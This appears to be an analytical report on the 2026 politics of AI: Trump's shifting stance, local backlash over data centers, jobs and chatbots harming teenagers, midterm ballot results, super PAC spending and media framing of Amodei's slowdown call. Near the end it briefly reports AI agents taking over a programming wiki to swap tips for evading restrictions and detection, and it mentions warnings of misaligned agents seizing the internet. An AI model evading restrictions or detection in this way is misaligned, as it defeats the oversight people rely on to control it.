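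The choice of villains changed more than any other part of the case against slowing down. In mid-September Amodei was portrayed as part of a conspiracy, but 15 days later he was signing an agreement at Trump's table. China was still portrayed as a competitor, even while Trump was negotiating with Xi.

#### What changed besides the words

Trump's "hoax" posts changed no policy, and the June order remained in place. On the same day he called the danger a hoax, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models earlier in the year.

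Trump's "I don't mind guardrails" was not much of a reversal either, since he had said nearly the same thing in Ireland the day before the posts. The new name for AI was meant as a change of wording. The Accord and the task force went further by creating commitments and a body to deal with them. The December deadlines made some of those commitments easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies agreed to all this voluntarily, and none of it limits how fast they may develop AI. Trump's policy on slowing AI development was the same in December as in September.

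Several explanations fit this record. The run of safety failures may have persuaded Trump or his advisers that the companies needed watching. That would explain the auditors, but he called the danger a hoax well after the most serious incident became public in July. Politics may also have played a part, because AI had become a liability for Republicans before the midterm elections. This fits the timing of the Accord well, but the December deadline less so, because the voting was over by then. However, a Democratic-controlled Congress was about to take office and might have written stricter rules.

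Voluntary audits could benefit the companies by reassuring customers and making binding laws seem less urgent. Basu described the Accord as formalizing self-regulation. Diplomacy with China could explain the talk of guardrails in November, but not an agreement among American companies two months earlier.

It's also possible that Trump changed his mind very little. He consistently wanted fast development, an American lead and no strict regulation, and he may have found "self-policing" easier to defend than "hoax". That would explain why every remedy was voluntary, but not why the White House set deadlines, unless it expected someone to check whether they were met.

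## The backlash over jobs, data centers and children

Trump's September posts treated opponents of data centers and people who fear superintelligence as one "conspiracy". In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) considered this bad politics as well as bad policy. The two groups overlap, but they have different complaints. People who fear superintelligence worry about what AI may become. Those who object to a nearby data center worry about the noise, their electricity bills and a company that never consulted them, and they would still have these complaints if AI stopped improving.

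The third account is that rich companies are imposing AI on people who didn't ask for it, and that the harm has already begun. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both make versions of this argument. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) calls one group of campaigners "AI Populists" and says they think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Some of their complaints have much better evidence than others.

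### Jobs

Much of the alarm about jobs comes from company heads. When Amodei warned about entry-level jobs in May 2025, he also said unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. That summer Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted that AI would replace half of America's white-collar workers.

By November 2026 nothing like this had happened. Unemployment stood at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or around 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

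The true share could be higher or lower. A chief executive may prefer to credit AI for cuts caused by weak sales. But the count misses jobs lost when a firm stops recruiting graduates, because no one is laid off. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to look for these losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such fall.

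This fits what Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard in Michigan. Young union members told him they were anxious about the careers they were just starting (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Some feared going into debt to learn a skill that AI would soon make worthless. A low unemployment rate in 2026 can't reassure them much, because they need to know what the job market will be like in 2030.

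Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend, which is more than all the layoffs companies had blamed on AI. An out-of-work graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Still, a ban on data centers would put some people out of work in the short run.

### Data centers

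Complaints about data centers are more concrete. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists demand for water and electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. Developers offer investment, jobs and property tax revenue in return.

Electricity bills matter most to voters, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), but a new data center doesn't always raise them. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents for each. A new data center buys another 250 million. If serving it costs an extra $10 million a year, the average price falls to 8.8 cents, because the utility spreads its fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. If it needs new power plants and lines costing $50 million a year, the average price rises to 12 cents, though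 regulators can keep the increase off other customers' bills by making the data center pay for the new plants and lines.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that growing demand for electricity had tended to lower a state's average prices in recent years. But spare capacity has been running out. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds capacity auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years, and customers cover the cost. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2024 auction to data centers, so residents of the region have good reason to worry about their bills.

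The complaint about water is weaker nationally than locally. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what public suppliers draw. The figure has certainly grown since, and one large site can use as much water as a small town, which is a serious problem in a desert.

People also object to who decides on data centers and who benefits from them. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost about $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told her that rural Texans had noticed that the same officials were closing their schools for lack of money. Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organizers had been fighting these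 projects for years.

Better information may not win such people over. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek panel that people in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When someone explained that the buildings support Netflix and GPS, participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centers should be built.

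### Children and chatbots

The suicides of two teenagers did much to make chatbots a child-safety issue. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

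Neither case shows how often chatbots contribute to a suicide, since many troubled teenagers use them and most would have been troubled anyway. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was more than a million people a week out of around 800 million users of all ages. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse, but with that many people at risk, even a small flaw in its replies could hurt many of them.

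Many young people also use companion chatbots. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who treated AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to want such a friend. About 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

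The companies have faced legal and financial consequences. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025, and in January 2026 it and its partner Google agreed to settle Garcia's case. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight states' attorneys general sued OpenAI that same month over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

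### Creative work and dignity

Artists and writers complain that AI companies took their work without permission and now sell products that compete with them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement covered the piracy but did not resolve the broader complaint about training without permission.

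The backlash is about control as well as money. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their contract now stops studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Writers can choose to use AI if the studio agrees. The strike won them the right to decide, which many opponents of data centers also want.

### The votes of November 3

On the day of the 2026 midterms, 10 states held local votes on data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 measures, all of which, in CNBC's words, would restrict construction "in different ways". That isn't quite right. By Mills's breakdown, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews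 of industrial projects. (Reason says the industry's opponents lost two contests, but the other counts agree on one.)

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other communities banned data centers outright, while four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. Illinois had seven, some of them advisory. A Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, had already approved a ban by 86% to 14%, which stopped a project almost ready for construction, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*.

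The places behind the 40 wins in 41 contests aren't a random sample of America. A town usually votes on data centers because a developer has proposed one or residents have organized against them. Wider polls also show opposition, though less strongly. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reports. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

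The law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions. Members of Congress are much further apart. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97.

### What AI did in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but in a poll by Buchanan's firm, only 1% said AI had driven theirs. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5% of respondents in an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue.

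These results conflict less than they seem to, because the exit poll let people call any number of issues important, while the other polls made them choose one. A voter who cares most about prices but also blames data centers for her electricity bill would be counted in the 56% but not in the 1%. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that more voters cited corruption and the cost of living than AI.

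Candidates thought the subject would help them. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. But Democrats who led with data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers by then, so the ads no longer distinguished the candidates who ran them. Democrats may also have used the message most in hard-to-win seats.

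Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters". This is weak evidence that supporting AI hurt them, because Newsweek didn't compare them with Republicans who kept similar seats, and most Republicans lean toward supporting data centers anyway.

#### The campaign money

Groups for and against AI regulation spent heavily through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants one light federal law in place of state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors such as Marc Andreessen. Its rival, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier companies and is backed by one of them, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Gage reports. Sledge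 (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections.

The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Then they largely withdrew. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

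By Gage's count, industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million over the whole cycle, while safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

| Groups | Record in November, by Gage's account |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
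| Public First, backing Democrats | Won all four races Gage lists |
| Public First, backing Republicans | Won one of the five races Gage lists |
| Two populist groups, opposing candidates | All of their targets lost |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its own record gives reason to doubt this. It wanted safety rules whichever party it was backing, yet its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, as one would expect if party mattered far more than AI. The populists' 11 wins out of 11 are also less impressive than they seem. Both groups counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had only 10 targets, and nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans.

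In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI didn't decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the results made strong AI laws much more likely. That seems right, because politicians may act on the belief that people lost their seats over AI, whether or not they did.

### Who wants a moratorium

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to halt new large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on those that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that projects seeking more than 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid, and that 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict data centers. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium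 earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

*‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that the industry feared Hochul's order would embolden Democrats elsewhere. Gina Hinojosa did call for a moratorium in Texas and then won the governorship. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that some New York lawmakers and environmental advocates think Hochul hasn't gone far enough, and that in December a bill with stricter permanent rules was on its way to her desk.

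Other Democratic governors prefer regulation. Willis and Wintrode (2026) report in *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* that Wes Moore of Maryland proposed data center rules without a pause. Sundberg (2026) reports in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* that Washington's Bob Ferguson did much the same, while environmental justice groups there say only a moratorium will protect the communities most at risk.

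Democrats in Congress are also split. Progressives allied with Sanders want moratoriums and protections for workers. Business-friendly Democrats tend to prefer community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises money or services to its neighbors (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). Mamo opposes a national ban because some regions want the investment.

Towns and counties are already regulating data centers themselves. One tracker counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, including ordinary regulations as well as moratoriums, according to *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026).

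### Two kinds of complaint

| | Warnings of extinction | The backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Villain | Companies racing to build AI they can't control | Billionaires, and officials who give them tax breaks |
| Victim | Everyone | Workers, children, artists and people who pay electricity bills |
| Time scale | Years from now | Already happening |
| Remedy | Slow or ban the most capable models | Moratoriums, job protections, age limits, lawsuits |

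Both camps distrust the companies and want more say over what they do. Mamo thought voters felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. A person who feels that way could easily sign petitions against both a data center and superintelligence. Persily thinks the executives' own warnings about jobs and other dangers made people more hostile to data centers. Campaigners also combine the two messages. Public First's committee for Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy, and an ad in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

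But the two camps can disagree about AI itself. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the left treats AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. Someone who thinks chatbots are just autocomplete has little reason to fear that later models will take over the world, and may even see talk of superintelligence as advertising.

Their remedies differ as well. A company could answer much of the backlash by building its own power plant, paying its neighbors generously and keeping children off its chatbots, all without delaying its next model. Most proposals on jobs wouldn't slow research either. Mamo suggests worker training and perhaps rules on AI-related layoffs, though he admits that officials would struggle to tell which layoffs AI had caused. A tax on automation might reduce demand for AI somewhat, but governments could also tax companies and share the money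 while AI development continued as fast as possible.

#### Would fewer data centers slow AI?

Developers turned away by one town can apply elsewhere, as in Loudoun County, and Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* notes that limits set by cities matter far less than state or national bans would. Supporters can reply that enough local limits would make computing power scarcer and more expensive everywhere. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that the effect on AI capacity "could be substantial". Hashim reports that after the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity. Technology stocks fell that week on fears of a slower buildout.

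Higher electricity prices alone wouldn't slow AI developers much. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so even doubling its price would raise the total by no more than 6%. Delays in building data centers would slow developers more. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing power and plans to double that within a year. If moratoriums delayed 45 of the 100 new units, it would end the year with 155 units instead of 200. It would have reached 155 after about seven and a half months on its original schedule, so it would be roughly four and a half months behind.

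That is longer than the two-month delay to the full automation of AI research that Lifland's group would expect from a 60–90 day wait after each model. But the example assumes no developer moves to another state or country. A company short of computing power can also choose what to cut. If it fears falling behind rivals, it may well raise prices for customers and keep its research at full speed.

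## How news, books and films pass the warnings on

Most people know about the danger of AI models breaking their instructions only from journalists, authors and filmmakers, because almost nobody outside the AI companies can watch it happen. By contrast, people who object to a data center can go and see it.

### From statement to audience

Five choices affect what reaches the public:

1. Selection: editors decide whether a statement is news and which part of it to report. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which put Amodei's September essay at 3,800 words. Axios' first story about it, by Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, had two sentences, and most of the second was about AI agents taking over the internet.
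2. Headline: an editor, who often isn't the reporter, reduces the story to about ten words.
3. Opponents: the critic whom a reporter quotes determines what the dispute seems to be about. Karpf would make it about who gets to set the pace, David Sacks about companies capturing their regulators, and Lifland about whether the plan is too weak.
4. Image: Fortune illustrated its article on the essay, by Nolan, with a photograph of Amodei at a working lunch for G7 leaders, which makes him look like a statesman. A robot with red eyes would have suggested a different story.
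5. Repetition: people pass the story on, and others see only what they passed on.

The headline probably matters most, because many people never read further. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2024) studied 35 million Facebook posts containing links and found that people shared about three-quarters of the links without clicking. Some may have read the story elsewhere first, but their friends still saw mainly a headline and a picture.

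### What the coverage emphasizes

At least through late 2024, most news about AI's dangers was not about extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected nearly 43,000 English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries had published since January 2022. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that described a negative impact. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these impacts by hand to develop categories, and the model then sorted the rest. An article could fall into several categories.

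| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. GPT-4o's exact category labels often differed from those of the human coders, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 51% and 7%. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%). The environmental share would surely be higher after the 2026 disputes over data centers.

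The same team used a different coding scheme in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), sorting 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories that MIT researchers had compiled. In the US, 37.3% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered AI safety, failures and limitations. That last category includes both warnings about human extinction and complaints that chatbots are unreliable. Someone could cite the 20% as proof that the media are obsessed with rogue AI, or the 7% as proof that they neglect it.

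Outlets also used the categories for different stories. Within the safety category, left-wing American outlets tended to write about weak guardrails and right-wing ones about AI destroying humanity. On misuse, the right worried that the government would make AI "woke", while the left worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. (Both samples leave out most articles behind paywalls, so they underrepresent some of the most influential newspapers.)

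North American reporters write about AI more negatively than reporters elsewhere, but they write about most things that way. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two AI models identify the moral of each story from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American morals more often involved risk, greed and exploitation. About 33% of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American articles that merely mentioned AI, or had turned up in the search by mistake, were negative, so North American journalists were, if anything, less negative about AI than about their other subjects.

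Piper and Pearman also found that the regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 once they adjusted for each article's tone. This result is less convincing because warning about AI usually makes an article sound negative, so the adjustment removes some of the caution they were trying to measure.

Older research found more positive coverage. A review of 30 studies, summarized in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found mostly positive evaluations and an economic framing. By contrast, *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading US dailies, describes a cautious tone and a focus on everyday uses. The dailies were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its makers or sellers, which suggests that quoting an outsider makes a story less positive.

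Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined a computer analysis of millions of articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. They identify three main debates about AI: whether to slow it down or speed it up, how developers produce its abilities, and whether it is more like a tool or a mind. They point out that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people default to frames they already know. Pacing is such a position, since it lies between stopping and carrying on as before.

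The three largest collections of articles end in 2024, so they can't show how the press covered pacing, but the headlines of September 2026 give some idea.

### A slowdown, a pause or a panic

Amodei wrote in bold type in the essay that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It was therefore fair for a headline to use the word "slowdown" but wrong to use "pause".

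Most outlets got this right. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) came closest to Amodei's own words. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown* ran nearly the same text in Turkey under a blunter headline. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) had perhaps the best headline, because it gave his reason.

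Other editors added to what Amodei had proposed. Axios called the slowdown "immediate", although the only step that took effect at once was Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. The New York Times called it "global" in its opening sentence, although global coordination was the last of Amodei's three steps and he wasn't sure how far it was possible. Fortune used three labels on one page. Its headline was about slowing "the race toward AI 'superintelligence'", its title for search engines and social media described Amodei's call to "pace" AI, and its web address contained the words "global panic". The address may preserve a headline that editors later dropped, as addresses sometimes do.

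The word "pause" in The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026) contradicted the essay. Readers of the Pakistani newspaper could easily have concluded that Amodei had come to support the 2023 letter. The article quoted him as saying that people didn't need to panic yet.

In December, just after Amodei had again rejected a pause in his second essay, Fox Business published *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). The condition was a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China. An editor could just as accurately have written that Amodei opposed a pause unless China joined it. Both versions describe the same position, but they would give skimmers opposite ideas of where he stood.

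Some news reports also dropped the qualifications from Amodei's most frightening warning. He worried that agents could take over the internet in 6–12 months if they stayed as badly aligned as OpenAI's. The Associated Press kept the full range, but Axios warned that "rogue AI agents" could do it in as little as six months, and the summary of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* was similar. Both left out the later half of his range and the assumption that companies would fail to fix the alignment problem.

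The Associated Press also did the most to show readers that there was a dispute. It quoted supportive statements from Altman and Musk, and a second former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, who feared that humanity "may not survive this transition". It mentioned critics who thought earlier warnings were a way to build excitement, and it noted that the companies' stock market plans gave them a motive. It reported that some researchers object to calling AI "rogue" when it is pursuing a goal that people set.

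### The quarrel over free will

Two months later Amodei had a better reason to complain. On November 25 Axios published a scoop by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. That title appeared when people shared the story, while the headline on the page was about "surrendering human free will". The first sentence was milder, reporting a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Someone who lets an autopilot land a plane gives up some decision-making power but keeps her free will. The illustration, a computer cursor cutting puppet strings, fit the more dramatic reading.

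Axios' evidence was mixed. Unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions said that some employees expected people to hand over authority and often thought they should. A slide from several years earlier, which came out in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also listed things that Amodei had said or written himself:

- He told The New York Times in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.
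- He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first.
- In 2024 he wrote about a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people.

The rivals who pushed back were Alexandr Wang of Meta, who opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman, who wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills acknowledged that neither had named Anthropic, so the link to its "vision" was partly Axios' interpretation.

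Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the issue was whether AI should govern people, and that AI should always answer to legitimate democratic processes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he treated individual tasks separately. He thought letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug was often clearly desirable and would save many lives. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building different products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. But Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that the AI industry is finding it harder to separate whether machines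 should govern people from how much work and decision-making to hand over to them.

Amodei was right about the headline, since none of the remarks Mills quoted amounts to giving up free will. She also quoted him saying that people should stay in charge in many cases, even when they make worse decisions than AI. But Axios had a point about the rest, because Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks works well for cars and cancer drugs but badly for an economy in which AI decides who gets what, though he raised that only as a possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

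Amodei's denial then spread the accusation further. Most of the follow-up headlines repeated the word "surrender", and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) dropped "free will", so he seemed to be denying that he wanted people to submit entirely to machines. Newsweek's headline, on Castro's article, presented Amodei as the one giving the warning. No headline mentioned that, in the same reply, he had said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI and to limit its ability to build more powerful systems.

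### A scenario, a book and two documentaries

Longer works give their authors more control, because nobody else chooses the headline. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, tells the story of a race to superintelligence month by month. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down in time to keep control. A YouTube adaptation by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has had millions of views.

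The scenario also reached Vice President JD Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US might ever need to pause. Vance responded by asking what would happen if China didn't pause too, and said he feared Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. There is no sign that Kokotajlo moved him toward supporting a slowdown.

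The title *AI 2027* is easy to remember, but it leads many people to take 2027 as the predicted date of human extinction. Humanity survives that year in both of the scenario's endings. Kokotajlo has since moved his own forecast later, which gave skeptics another failed prediction to cite.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes its whole argument, so people can repeat it without having opened the book. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list in September 2025 and drew reviews in major newspapers, some of them scathing. Sales are evidence of the book's reach, but not that it changed readers' minds. People who buy a book with that title are probably already more worried than average, and no published study seems to have compared readers' opinions before and after reading it.

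There is no such study of the recent documentaries either. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, co-directed by Daniel Roher, opened at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and reached American cinemas in March. In it, Roher interviews people who fear AI as well as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. *The Thinking Game*, a much more flattering film about Hassabis and his company, Google DeepMind, seems to have had a far larger audience. The company put it on YouTube for free in November 2025, and Hassabis said it had 200 million views within four weeks. A view can last a few seconds, so certainly fewer people watched the whole film.

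### What *The Day After* did

Campaigners hope a film can do for AI what *The Day After*, ABC's drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, supposedly did for nuclear weapons. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, used the drama as a model in their 2023 talk "The A.I. Dilemma". About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on November 20, 1983, far more than saw Roher's film.

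Researchers expected the broadcast to change opinions. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman surveyed people before and after it and found that the film raised the salience of nuclear war, making viewers think about it more, but did little to change their views on defense policy. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University ran national telephone polls just before and just after the broadcast and also found almost no change in opinion on arms control.

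This is less surprising than it sounds, because almost everyone in 1983 already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. The film also didn't recommend a policy, so supporters of a nuclear freeze and supporters of more missiles could each think it proved them right. Viewers then heard rival frames immediately afterward, in a live ABC discussion where Henry Kissinger, Carl Sagan and others disagreed about what to do.

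The best evidence that *The Day After* influenced anyone concerns Ronald Reagan, who watched it at Camp David in October 1983. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the US had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent nuclear war, so at first he drew much the same conclusion as before. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. People who credit the film for this often leave out other events from those years, including a NATO exercise in November 1983 that alarmed Soviet leaders and, later, Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power.

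A film warning about superintelligence would first have to persuade its audience that the danger is real. In 1983 everybody already knew that nuclear bombs existed and what two of them had done to Japan. A film about AI could therefore change more opinions, but viewers could also dismiss it much more easily.

### Science fiction helps and hurts

Fiction about computers has reached presidents too. In June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether something like that could happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. In 2023 Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is an AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that it gave the president "plenty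 more to worry about". Biden was already concerned, though, and his officials were working on his executive order on AI before he saw the film.

Films about machines that turn on their makers give audiences familiar images, so campaigners don't have to explain the idea from scratch. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in a 2018 study that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, since people who dislike such weapons may also enjoy films in which they go wrong.

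But familiar images also give people an easy reason to dismiss a warning. LeCun and Zador called their essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, and Trump told the All-In Summit that "the robots will not be taking over". Neither phrase answers Hinton's argument about control, but both make anyone who repeats that argument sound as if they got it from a film. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that some newspapers instead compare AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. This avoids the problem because those dangers are real, but the comparisons bring in assumptions of their own, such as the idea that a few governments control the technology.

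Science fiction can also make people overlook AI dangers that don't resemble it. Nolan reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. A person who expects dangerous AI to look like the Terminator could read about this and mistake it for a spam problem.

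## What polls show, and how question wording changes the answer

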